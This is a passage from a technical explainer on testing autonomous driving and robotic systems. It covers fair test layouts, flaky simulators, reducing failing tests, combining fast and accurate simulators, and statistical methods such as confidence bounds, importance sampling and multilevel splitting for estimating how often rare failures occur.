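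Each six-waypoint test merges far more than two tests, since it covers 20 triples. Suppose the robot fails on the order D, F, C, A, B, E and passes the other nine tests. Fifteen of the 20 triples in the failed test also occur in tests the robot passed. If the failure depends on one triple and happens every time that triple occurs, only five triples could be the cause: D-C-B, F-C-E, F-A-B, C-A-E and D-B-E. The tester can then run a shorter test for each. If the robot passes all five, the cause may be a longer sequence or something particular to the layout.

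### Coverage, diversity and severity

Testers who can't run every candidate usually choose by one of three rules:

| Rule | Which tests to pick | Main advantage | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | at least one for every item on a list | the tester knows what is missing and when to stop | nobody put the dangerous item on the list |
| Diversity | tests that differ as much as possible | needs no complete list | the differences may not matter to the system |
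| Severity | tests that bring the system closest to failure | finds failures with few runs | many tests expose the same fault |

The crash records show how coverage and diversity differ. The 20 clusters that Parashar and Fan used represented only 11 of the 14 templates in their data. A tester following a coverage rule could have picked one crash from each of the 14 templates and had six tests left. Clustering instead gave several tests to the most common template, in which both vehicles drive straight through an intersection. The extra tests were useful if the accounts described different mistakes, but clustering left three templates untested.

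Test layouts need an upper limit on severity, because no system can pass the hardest ones. The CCTest method calculates the most difficult situation that a vehicle could still handle, given its braking distance and acceleration. Engineers who reviewed the method for *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) considered it highly valuable, because differences between versions of a system are clearest near the limits of safe driving.

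The rules work best at different stages. Coverage is well suited to choosing sequences, because a tester can count orders and triggers. For each sequence, the tester can search for a severe layout that a competent system could still pass, and add layouts that differ from it if the budget allows.

### What industry uses

*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers. Among those who test complete driving systems built from separate modules, about 72% used scenarios based on expert knowledge, and most of these respondents worked in industry. For tests of single modules, about 61% used recorded driving data. Search-based generation was more common in research institutes. Since 59 respondents came from such institutes, the survey may overstate how much companies use this method.

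Song and colleagues worked with 21 practitioners at one large car manufacturer, so their findings are more detailed but may not apply elsewhere. The company already runs coverage-driven tests based on real driving data and uses statistical sampling that moves step by step towards rarer and more dangerous situations.

The practitioners listed 12 open questions about testing, and six of them were about completeness, such as which coverage measures to use and how much testing is enough. Five practitioners then rated the questions, and the two rated highest were both about *end-to-end* systems, in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into driving actions. Song and colleagues searched for research on these two questions and selected 17 of 1,389 papers. Sixteen proposed ways to generate critical scenarios, and only one addressed completeness. Researchers on end-to-end systems have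 evidently concentrated on making test scenarios severe, while the company also needs to know what its tests have left out.

Many of the company's scenarios are recordings of real drives that engineers can't freely modify, and several of the proposed methods need a chain of tools that would be hard to fit into its existing process. The practitioners also doubted whether scenarios generated only to break a requirement were realistic.

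One of the 17 papers describes a search for deadlocks, in which several automated vehicles wait for each other indefinitely. A deadlock is a typical failure sequence because nothing collides and each vehicle may have a good reason to wait. The practitioners considered deadlocks less critical than collisions and not a current priority.

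## Running the test and deciding what a failure means

If a car stops in front of a barrier and never moves again, its planner may be faulty, or the tester may have built a course that no car could finish. The two cases look the same from the trackside, so before the run the tester should check that a car can finish the course.

### Could a correct system pass?

Graebener and colleagues call a test fair if a system that makes correct decisions can pass it. Whether a decision is correct depends on what the system may assume about its surroundings, and *Flow-Based Reactive Test Synthesis* lists four such assumptions. The examples in the table break these assumptions on the nine-cell grid, where the car starts in A and has to reach I.

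```
A  B  C
D  E  F
G  H  I
```

| The system may assume that | An environment that breaks the assumption |
| --- | --- |
| obstacles are fixed (walls), open and close (doors), or are moving agents whose dynamics it knows | a patch of oil in E, which blocks no move but changes where a move ends |
| the environment never makes harm unavoidable | a barrier between E and F that the car can see only when it is too late to brake |
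| the environment never cuts off every path to the goal | walls between F and I and between H and I |
| if the system and the environment get stuck reacting to each other, the system can break out and take another path | doors in those two places, where the one the car approaches always shuts and the other opens |

In the last example, a path to the goal exists at every moment, yet the car never gets in. Walls can't cause this because they don't react, so a fixed layout only has to meet the first three assumptions.

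A path search on the transition graph checks the third assumption. It can't check the first two, because the graph contains no gap widths, sight lines or braking distances. The tester has to measure those on the course, or have a person drive the course first. If the person completes it in the same vehicle, at least one correct run exists.

### Pass, failure or inconclusive

The system has to start where the tester puts it, move only in ways its model allows, avoid the obstacles and achieve its mission goal. A run passes if the system does all this and the tester also sees the test objective met. It fails if the system breaks any of these obligations in an environment that kept to the assumptions.

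Other runs are inconclusive. A barrier may have fallen over, or the tester may have stopped the run too early. A car may also miss a waypoint by reaching the goal through a gap that isn't in the graph. The car's model doesn't allow that move, but the mistake is in the graph, so the tester should correct the graph and repeat the test.

### Waiting and time limits

As in the parking test, no finite run can refute "eventually reach I" as long as a path to I remains, because the car might still arrive later.

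Suppose the tester wants to see the car pass through C and puts walls between E and F, E and H, and G and H. One car always moves to the open neighbouring cell that is closest to I in a straight line, and prefers a sideways move if two cells are equally close. It drives to E, where walls block the way to F and H, and steps back to D. From D, the closest cell is E again:

A, B, E, D, E, D, E, D, …

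A second car drives the same way until it enters E for the third time. Then it plans a complete route and continues through B, C and F to I. It arrives after ten moves, while a car that planned from the start would need four.

The two cars behave identically for the first six moves, so a run of six moves or fewer can't distinguish them. A time limit replaces "eventually" with a requirement that a finite run can refute, such as "within twelve moves". With that limit, the first car fails and the second passes. With a limit of eight moves, both fail, although the second car would have arrived two moves later.

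*Flow-Based Reactive Test Synthesis* assumes only that the engineer allows a reasonable amount of time. A time limit based on a real requirement, such as how long a parking car may hold up traffic, is better. Recording the arrival time as well lets other engineers apply a different limit without repeating the run.

In a fixed layout, the tester can sometimes reach a verdict without a limit. The first car has no memory and the walls don't move, so when it enters E for the second time, it is in the same situation as before and must repeat itself. Four moves are enough to show that it will never arrive. This reasoning doesn't work for the second car, because its state includes a count of its visits to E, which the tester can't see. It also doesn't work if the car's sensor readings vary between visits.

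A time limit can also make verdicts unstable. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran 1,000 random tests ten times each with the driving program built into the BeamNG simulator. One requirement was to reach the destination before the simulation ended. In 227 of the tests, the car met this requirement in some runs but not in others.

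### Finding the smallest layout that still fails

A failing layout often contains obstacles that have nothing to do with the failure. The tester can find them by removing one at a time and repeating the run. For the first car, this gives:

| Wall removed | Route | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| between G and H | A, B, E, D, E, D, … | still fails |
| between E and F | A, B, E, F, I | arrives |
| between E and H | A, B, E, H, I | arrives |

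Only the two walls at E matter. They form a corner pocket that the car keeps driving back into. Without the third wall, the car could avoid C by driving through D, G and H, but the tester doesn't need to force it through C to find the cause.

This reduced layout is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any single element makes the failure disappear. A 1-minimal layout isn't always the smallest possible one, because the failure may persist when two obstacles are removed together, even if it disappears when either is removed alone.

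With dozens of obstacles, it is faster to remove large groups first and smaller ones later. *Delta debugging*, a standard method for shrinking failing inputs, works this way. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, use it to shorten the run rather than the layout. In their worked example, a camera-steered rover leaves its track at the 17th of 20 recorded positions. The failure still occurs when the rover starts from the 9th position or the 13th, but not from the 15th. It also occurs from the 14th, so the four positions from the 14th to the 17th are enough to reproduce it.

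Each restart uses the rover's recorded position and orientation, but not its speed or anything stored in its memory. The length of the shortened run is therefore a useful clue to the cause of a failure sequence. If the failure appears only when the run starts much earlier, the cause may be something that builds up along the way.

Both kinds of reduction can go wrong if the system doesn't behave the same way every time. Suppose a failure occurs in 60% of runs. A reduced test with the same failure rate still has a 40% chance of passing on a single try, and the tester would then wrongly put the removed part back. The chance of getting five such reductions right in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

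Valle and colleagues run each reduced test 30 times by default. They use one statistical test to check whether the failure is about as frequent as before and another to check whether it is the same kind of failure. Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that two failures are the same, so the tester should still look at the reduced run.

Thirty runs per step take a long time. A faster version of the method provisionally accepts a reduced test if one run reproduces the failure, and does all 30 runs only if that run doesn't reproduce it or the search is nearly finished. Valle and colleagues tried both versions on software that assigns lifts to passengers. The reduced tests reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals in all six scenarios, and every time in three of them. Valle and colleagues think this is because the reduction removed earlier parts of the run in which chance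 could change what happened later.

### Deciding which part is at fault

Next, the tester replays the reduced run and looks for the first entry in the log that is wrong.

| First thing that is wrong | Likely fault |
| --- | --- |
| the car's map lacks a wall that stands on the course | perception |
| the map is right, but the planned move is a bad one | planner |
| the plan is right, but the steering or braking commands don't match it | controller |
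| the commands are right, but the car ends up somewhere the graph doesn't allow | abstraction |

In the grid example, the car's map shows both walls at E. The car carries out every planned move, and all of the moves exist in the graph. The fault is therefore in the planner, which has no way to record that E was a dead end. The tester can confirm this by changing only the planner, for example so that it records visited cells, and rerunning the same layout. To confirm a perception fault, the tester can give the planner the true positions of the walls and see whether the failure disappears.

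The last row of the table is the hardest to judge. If a car slides into the next cell on a wet floor, the controller may have braked too late, or the graph may include a stop that no car could make on that surface.

### When the same test gives different results

The simulator may also cause a failure. A test is *flaky* if its result changes between runs of the same system and layout. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked for such tests in two widely used simulators, CARLA and MetaDrive. The table combines their results with those of Amini and colleagues. Both groups ran every test ten times.

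| Study | Simulator and driving program | Tests | Flaky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, built-in controller | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| | CARLA, Pylot | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| | CARLA, Transfuser | 100 | 0–40% |
| | BeamNG, built-in program | 1,000 | 22–74% |
| | BeamNG, built-in program, empty one-lane road | 1,000 | 1% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues | CARLA, TransFuser++ | 220 | 44% |
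| | MetaDrive, built-in program | 1,000 | 0.3% |

The ranges cover up to four requirements, such as staying in the lane or keeping a distance from other vehicles. Osikowicz and colleagues also call a test flaky if the number of violations changes, even if the car fails every time. Their two experiments used different driving programs and scenarios, so the gap between 44% and 0.3% isn't a fair comparison of the simulators.

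Fixed layouts are probably less flaky than tests with traffic. The empty road had one of the lowest rates of flakiness, and *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* found only 1% to 5% of its road tests flaky. In CARLA, collisions with other vehicles and driving much slower than the surrounding traffic varied most, while collisions with static objects varied little. But in the BeamNG tests with traffic, the requirement to keep a distance from static objects and the pavement was still flaky in about a third of the tests, so a tester shouldn't rely on one run even when only the obstacles matter.

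Some researchers discard flaky tests, as the road-test study did, but this can throw away real failures. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found something physically impossible in only one, where the street disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground. In eight others, a car driven by Pylot sometimes stopped for no apparent reason or did not move after a traffic light turned green. A single run could easily have missed these failures. When the search ran each test ten times and kept the worst result, Pylot came too close to another vehicle in 66 of 1,000 tests, compared with 19 when it ran each test once. A tester should therefore report how many runs failed, such as "three of ten", rather than a single pass or fail.

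Osikowicz and colleagues compare two runs step by step to find where the variation comes from. They attribute it to the simulator if the sensor data differs first, and to the driving program if it chooses a different action after receiving identical data. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the runs diverged within the first three sets of sensor data, which suggests that the cause is how the simulator sets up the scene. More generally, suspected causes of variation include rounding errors, parallel tasks finishing in a different order, and code that depends on real time, so that a slower computer can change the result.

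### Combining a fast simulator with an accurate one

The same test can also have different outcomes in different simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs the same tests in more than one simulator and prioritizes those with the same outcome in each, on the assumption that they are less likely to be flaky. This takes more computation because every test runs several times.

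Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, instead combine an accurate simulator with one that is 1.8 to 4 times as fast. The fast simulator tells the driving program exactly where the obstacles are and uses a simplified model of how the car moves. The method works as follows:

1. Run a sample of scenarios in both simulators and record whether they agree on pass or fail.
2. Train a classifier to predict agreement from the scenario's settings, such as the speed of the car.
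3. Let an evolutionary search propose new scenarios. If the classifier gives a probability of agreement above 0.8, use the fast simulator. Otherwise, use the accurate one.
4. Rerun the reported failures in the accurate simulator, and count only those that it confirms.

Sorokin and colleagues trained the classifiers on 592 scenarios. They tested Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, with a pedestrian crossing the road and with a vehicle cutting in. They also tested FrenetiX, a motion planner, on a lane change in motorway traffic. The table gives the average number of confirmed failures over six runs with equal time budgets.

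| Method | Pedestrian | Cut-in | Lane change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast simulator only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Accurate simulator only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
| Accurate simulator, with a model that predicts some scores | 164 | 88 | 37 |
| SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the accurate simulator alone, with 31% fewer accurate simulations. It also found more kinds of failure. Collecting the training data took 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini. Including that time raises the average time per failure found from 44 to 62 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for the method that predicts scores.

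Sorokin and colleagues' comparison with a random choice of simulator suggests that the classifier explains only part of the gains they credit to it. With FrenetiX, SimFusion found 22% more failures than random choice, which implies that random choice found about 36, more than twice as many as the accurate simulator alone. Speed doesn't fully explain the gains either, because in the cut-in scenario SimFusion found more failures than the accurate simulator alone despite running slightly fewer tests (305 against 320). This may be because each simulator's scores lead the search to different scenarios.

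The fast simulator did not predict failures reliably. It reproduced only 11% of the accurate simulator's failures with Autoware Mini and 25% with FrenetiX. The reported overall agreement is 78.5% for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but the precision and recall figures in the same paper imply that these two numbers are swapped. They also imply that false alarms in the fast simulator were more common than missed failures, which contradicts the paper's text.

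Sorokin and colleagues also used the accurate simulator to rerun a sample of tests that had passed in the fast one. In the pedestrian scenario, 20% failed, and in the lane-change scenario, 16% did. SimFusion is therefore a good way to find failures, but a pass in its fast simulator isn't enough to clear a layout. All three scenarios involved moving road users, so the numbers may differ for fixed obstacles.

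### What to check again on real hardware

In these comparisons the accurate simulator serves as the ground truth, but it can be wrong too. *SensoDat* notes that drones have behaved differently in real and simulated versions of the same test.

Engineers usually test a mathematical model of the controller first, then the real software in a simulated world, and then real hardware connected to a simulator. The last stage can reveal timing problems. For example, Valle and colleagues' rover takes a varying amount of time to process each camera image, so its position when it reacts also varies. Running the software on the rover's own computer shows whether those delays matter in practice.

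Other questions need a test track. A simulator can't establish whether the camera recognises a grey barrier in low sun, or how far the car slides on the actual surface. The tester also has to check again that the test is fair, because a barrier 20 cm out of place may close the only route or open a new one.

Reduced layouts are a good place to start because they have fewer walls to set up. The tester should also rebuild some layouts that the system passed in simulation, because a simulator can miss real failures as well as produce false ones. Each layout needs several runs. A failure that occurs in 30% of runs, both in simulation and on the track, has a 34% chance of not appearing in three track runs, so three successful runs are not enough to dismiss it as a simulator error.

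## What the tests can say about rare failures

Reproducing a failure on a test track proves that the system can fail in that sequence. Anyone who has to approve the system also needs to know how often it will fail this way in use. Engineers can't estimate this from a layout that forces the sequence alone, because the layout makes a rare situation happen on every run.

### The 59-run example

Suppose a driverless delivery van enters a certain kind of dead end in 1 mission in 10,000 and fails to get out 5% of the time. The failure rate from this sequence is 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.000005, or five per million missions.

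If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, N runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^N. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs this to be at most 0.05, so

N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

In random missions, the probability of failure p is 0.000005 per mission, so a tester needs about 600,000 missions to be likely to see a failure. A layout that forces the system into the dead end raises p to 0.05, and 59 runs are enough. The layout reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of about 10,000 because only about one in 10,000 random missions reaches the dead end.

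The same formula shows what a clean record is worth. If the van gets out in all N runs, the tester can rule out any p for which such a record would have had less than a 5% chance. With 95% confidence, then,

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

After n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. After 59 clean runs in the dead end, the bound is about 5%. To get a bound of five in a million directly, the tester would need 600,000 clean random missions.

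*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) traces the same rule to the safety standard ISO 21448. The distance a car must drive without a failure is −ln α divided by the accepted failure rate, where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. If the accepted rate were one needless emergency braking per million kilometres, the car would have to drive about three million kilometres without one.

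A car that fails in any of the 59 runs fails the test. The tester can't keep adding runs until the average looks better, because each extension gives an unsafe car another chance to pass. A tester who wants to allow one failure in the dead end has to decide that in advance, and then needs 93 runs.

### Putting the rarity back in

The forced runs estimate only the 5%, so the tester has to get the "1 in 10,000" from field data and multiply the two. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, extend this to a whole system. They divide everything the system may encounter into classes, multiply each class's frequency in use by the probability of failure in that class, and add the results. The table shows this calculation for three invented sequences.

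| Sequence | Frequency in use | Failures when it occurs | Failures per million missions | Forced runs for a 95% chance of one failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dead end | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 5 | 59 |
| low fuel | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 598 |
| tight parking spot | 1 in 20 | 0.01% | 5 | about 30,000 |

All three sequences contribute equally to the risk, but forcing helps far more with the dead end than with the parking spot.

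Forced tests may find more or fewer of the important faults than random missions, depending on which sequences contain them. If a tester divides the budget equally among 20 sequences, each gets 5% of the runs, and the dead end gets 500 times as many runs as it would in random missions. But if the fault is in a sequence that occurs in a third of all missions, random missions would reach it more than six times as often as the forced tests.

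Finding many faults may also do little to improve safety. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

The frequency estimated from field data is also uncertain. Suppose the van's logs show ten dead ends in 100,000 missions. With 97.5% confidence, the true frequency is below 18.4 in 100,000. After 59 runs without a failure, the failure probability is below 6.1% with the same confidence. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 lets the tester multiply such bounds if their allowed errors, here 2.5% each, are added. The result is an upper bound of about 11 failures per million missions at 95% confidence, more than twice what the tester would get by treating the frequency as exactly known.

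The logs may also come from an older version of the van. A new planner that prefers side streets will reach more dead ends, so the system itself affects how often the sequence occurs.

*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures how much of the space of possible scenarios is dangerous for a vehicle, regardless of how often each scenario occurs. It argues that this measure ranks highly automated vehicles in roughly the same order as crash rates would. That may be good enough for choosing between two vehicles, but an operator can't use it to estimate how many failures to expect. The measure gives a dangerous region that vehicles enter every day the same weight as an equally large one that they almost never enter.

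### Forcing a situation can change it

Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a forced dead end is as hard as one the van gets into by itself. The walls may make it easier, for example because a long white barrier is easier to detect than a hedge. They may make it harder by closing a driveway where the van would normally turn round.

The tests can also differ from normal use in why a van runs low on fuel. In use, a van may run low because its fuel gauge is faulty, and the same fault may stop it from refuelling. Walls force a van with a working gauge into the low-fuel state, and it refuels. The forced runs then measure how often vans with working gauges fail, which is lower than the failure rate among vans that run low in use.

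If the true failure probability in naturally occurring dead ends were 20% instead of 5%, the overall rate would be 20 in a million, and no number of extra forced runs would reveal this. The tester can compare the speeds, light and approach routes in the forced runs with those in the logs and adjust the layouts to match. Comparing outcomes helps less, because ten recorded dead ends without a failure only rule out a failure probability above 26%.

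### Why 59 repeats may count as one run

The bound of 3/N assumes N independent draws. If the system and the simulator are both deterministic, repeating the same layout 59 times gives the same run 59 times. The tester has then made one draw, and one success rules out only a failure probability above 95%.

The tester therefore has to vary the layout. For the dead end, they randomly sample its width, its depth, the parked cars and the van's starting position for each run, at the frequencies found in real use, but keep the walls that force the van in. Each new layout then needs a quick path search to check that it still forces the sequence.

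Random variation between runs only partly makes up for testing few layouts. Suppose a tester runs each of ten layouts six times without a failure. If the outcome depends mainly on the layout, those 60 runs provide little more evidence than ten independent runs. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is then closer to 26% than to the 5% that 60 independent runs would give.

The draws must also come from the conditions of use. A search steered towards failures produces failures at a rate that depends on the search, as a test of a commercial self-driving truck shows. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated another vehicle cutting in front of the truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They chose the errors in three ways:

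| How the errors arose | Simulations | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| at random, from the assumed error distribution | 2,000 | none |
| from an adversary trained by reinforcement learning | 300 | 94.6% |
| from a diffusion model trained towards likely failures | 300 | about 3% |

None of these percentages is the truck's collision rate. However, the 2,000 random runs had no collisions, which puts the probability of one below about 0.15% for this manoeuvre and error distribution. The adversary mostly found variations on the same pattern, using errors far less probable than the diffusion model's.

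Even the bound doesn't apply directly to real roads. Warner and colleagues assumed the largest sensor errors that a specification would allow, rather than measuring those of a real sensor, and reasoned that a better sensor should be at least as safe. They classed four of the nine collisions from the diffusion model as physically unavoidable given the truck's brakes, so only five counted against the planner.

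### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* lets a tester make failures more frequent and still estimate their true rate, by tracking how much the sampling overrepresents them. Suppose 1% of the dead ends the van meets in use have a narrow exit, and it fails in 10% of these and never in the others. The true failure probability is then 0.1% per dead end.

1. Write down how often each kind of layout occurs in use, here 1% narrow and 99% wide.
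2. Choose a *proposal*, a different distribution under which failures should be more common, such as 50% narrow and 50% wide.
3. Run 1,000 layouts drawn from the proposal. About 500 are narrow, and the van fails in about 50 of them.
4. Give each failure a weight equal to the layout's probability in use divided by its probability under the proposal. For narrow exits, this is 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02.
5. Add up the weights and divide by the number of runs: 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

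The relative error (the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value) is about 14%. Direct sampling would need about 53,000 runs to match it. In general, the number of direct runs needed for a given relative error grows in proportion to 1/P, where P is the failure probability (*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, 2025).

The method becomes unreliable when the proposal undersamples some of the failures. Suppose the van also fails in 0.1% of wide exits. Wide exits are so common that this doubles the true failure probability to about 0.2%. Among the 500 wide layouts in the test, there is a 61% chance that none fails. The estimate is then near 0.1%, half the true value, and the tester can't tell from the results that it is too low. If one fails, it has a weight of 1.98, almost a hundred times that of a narrow failure, and the estimate jumps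 to about 0.3%.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often language models produce rare outputs, calls this problem *under-coverage*. It warns that the estimate can collapse even when the proposal makes failures more frequent.

### Where the estimates went wrong

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) measured such errors on four simulated systems. The reference value for each system came from ten million runs. Each method then made ten estimates, each from 50,000 runs. The table gives the average error of the estimates.

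| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Direct sampling | Cross-entropy method | Reinforcement learning | New method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pendulum that a controller keeps upright | 2.0 | −39% | −54% | −41% | −4% |
| car approaching a pedestrian | 5.9 | +15% | −22% | −26% | −2% |
| aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 2.2 | +30% | −18% | −91% | −5% |
| fighter jet avoiding the ground | 6.6 | +39% | +63% | −91% | +6% |

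The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. The cross-entropy method sampled only one direction and so missed about half the failures. Its ten estimates were close together, so repeating the procedure would not have revealed the error. For aircraft collision avoidance, the reinforcement-learning method would estimate about 2 collisions in a million when the true figure is 22.

Seven of the eight averages for these two methods were too low. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and also more likely, because a sampler that never reaches a group of failures leaves them out of the total. Direct sampling doesn't have this bias, but 50,000 runs produce only about one pendulum failure per estimate, so its results vary enormously.

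The new method chooses the disturbance at each step according to the system's current state, so it can push the pendulum whichever way it is already leaning. Its average errors are within or close to the uncertainty of the reference values, which is about 4% to 7%. But a single estimate for the aircraft was off by 18% on average. These errors can be measured only because the failures are frequent enough for ten million direct runs to give a reference value. For a failure that occurs once in a billion runs, the tester would have no reference value to check against.

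Testers can limit the weights by drawing some runs from the distribution of conditions the system meets in use. If one run in ten comes from that distribution, no weight can exceed 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives error bounds that hold for a finite number of weighted runs. Standard bounds of this kind need a cap on the weights, and a high cap makes them loose.

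### Multilevel splitting

Another method, *multilevel splitting*, suits failures that develop in stages, because it estimates the probability of each stage separately. Suppose the van fails only if it drains its battery by entering the dead end and then driving back into it four more times. If each of these five stages has a probability of 0.1, independently of the others, the van fails in 0.1⁵ of its missions, or 1 in 100,000.

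1. Start 1,000 runs and stop each when the van enters the dead end or the mission ends. About 100 vans enter.
2. Save the complete state of those 100 runs at that moment, including the van's memory.
3. Start 1,000 new partial runs, ten from each saved state, with fresh random influences. Stop each when the van re-enters the dead end or the mission ends.
4. Repeat for the remaining stages, then multiply the five shares of runs that got through.

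The squared relative error of one share is (1 − 0.1) / (1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. For five independent stages these add up to 0.045, and the square root gives a relative error of about 21%. With N direct runs, the squared relative error is about 1 / (N × 0.00001), so direct sampling needs about 2.2 million full runs to match the relative error of these 5,000 partial ones. If the failure were ten times rarer, splitting would need one more stage, whereas direct sampling would need ten times as many runs.

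A layout that forces the van into the dead end does something similar. It skips the first stage, so every run tests what follows. The tester takes the probability of the first stage from field data.

The 21% is optimistic for most real systems, because runs that start from the same saved state resemble each other. If three of the 100 saved vans have a corrupted map and all later failures come from runs restarted from those three, the estimate depends on only three cases. Splitting also needs something random to happen after each restart, because if the van and its surroundings are deterministic, all ten copies do the same thing.

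*Subset simulation* avoids this difficulty by splitting over layouts instead of moments in a run. The tester draws 1,000 layouts as they occur in use and keeps the 100 with the lowest robustness scores, which sets a cutoff score. The tester then makes small random changes to these layouts, accepting changes so that the new layouts still score below the cutoff and otherwise appear in the same proportions as in use. The tester lowers the cutoff and repeats the process until the cutoff reaches the score that counts as failure. *SCARCE* (2026) describes the usual choice of keeping about a tenth of the layouts at each level.

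It also points out that the product equals the failure probability only if the last level exactly matches real failure. If the score measures the distance to obstacles, the method estimates how often the van hits something but leaves out runs in which it never gets out.

When failures lie in several separate regions, the samples can also get stuck near one of them and give a wrong estimate, as Kanjilal and Bect (2026) explain in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*. For the van, the 100 worst layouts at the first level might all have narrow exits, and small changes may never lead back to the wide exits where the van also fails. To address this, Kanjilal and Bect choose each level so that it keeps samples in several directions.

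According to the practitioners who worked with Song and colleagues, a key limitation of such methods is that a driving scenario takes many parameters to describe.

### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

All of these methods estimate the rate of failures that the tester has already defined. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead gives an upper bound on the probability that the next run will show a new kind of failure. The tester can check this bound after every run and stop once it is low enough.

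The test works like a betting game. To test whether the chance of a new kind of failure is still at least 10%, a gambler starts with a stake of 1. In the simplest version, each run without a new kind of failure multiplies the stake by 1.1, and each run with one multiplies it by 0.1. If the chance is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. The probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. If it reaches 20, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%.

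If no new failures appear, this takes 32 runs. A test with a length fixed in advance takes 29, so the freedom to stop at any time adds only three runs in this case. Li and colleagues combine many such games with different bets and starting times, because new kinds of failure are common at first and would ruin a gambler who started early.

The method was tested on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. Using a cheaper automatic judge with spot checks reduced the carefully checked labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

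A 10% chance of something new is still high for most safety purposes. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take at least 300,000 runs, even if none of them failed, because no method can give a bound below about 3/N from N runs without further assumptions. The runs must also resemble later use, or differ from it in a known way that weighting can correct. The bound treats all failures alike, so it can't limit the harm from a failure that is extremely rare and extremely harmful.

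### What fixed layouts leave out

Static obstacles such as walls can't reproduce failures that depend on when another driver brakes or speeds up. Reactive environments and searches over disturbances can, but to estimate a failure rate from their results, testers also need recordings of real traffic that show how often people act with that timing. An autonomous van may change how people behave around it, so old recordings can be misleading.

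Other failures depend on something the transition graph omits, such as a wet floor or a memory that fills up after nine hours of driving. The tester can add the missing variable to the graph, which increases the number of states, or choose its value at random within each layout. Some runs can start from the saved state of a vehicle that has been working all day. Track tests help with physical effects the simulator gets wrong, because more simulated runs reduce only the sampling error.

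Sequences that nobody thought to specify are harder to deal with. Crash records and hazard analysis suggest some, and coverage measures show which listed sequences are still untested. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, the variety of rare cases was still among the seven main demands practitioners and researchers had of testing.

Random missions are the only check that doesn't depend on anyone's list, so it makes sense to reserve part of the budget for them. But they give only a weak bound on the failure rate. If 10,000 random missions produce no failure, the total rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which is 60 times the dead end's contribution. Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways to reduce road testing and concluded that none could fully replace it, though they acknowledge that their ratings are subjective.

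After deployment, both factors in the calculation can change. If roadworks make dead ends five times as common, the rate rises from 5 to 25 in a million. The tester can calculate the new rate without any new runs if somebody is monitoring how often dead ends occur. ISO 21448 requires such monitoring in the field.

A software update may change the 5% itself, so clean runs of the old version are weak evidence about the new one. The tester has to repeat the forced runs on newly drawn layouts, in case the developers have tuned the system to the old ones. For the dead end, that means 59 runs per update, which is feasible, whereas 600,000 missions would not be.
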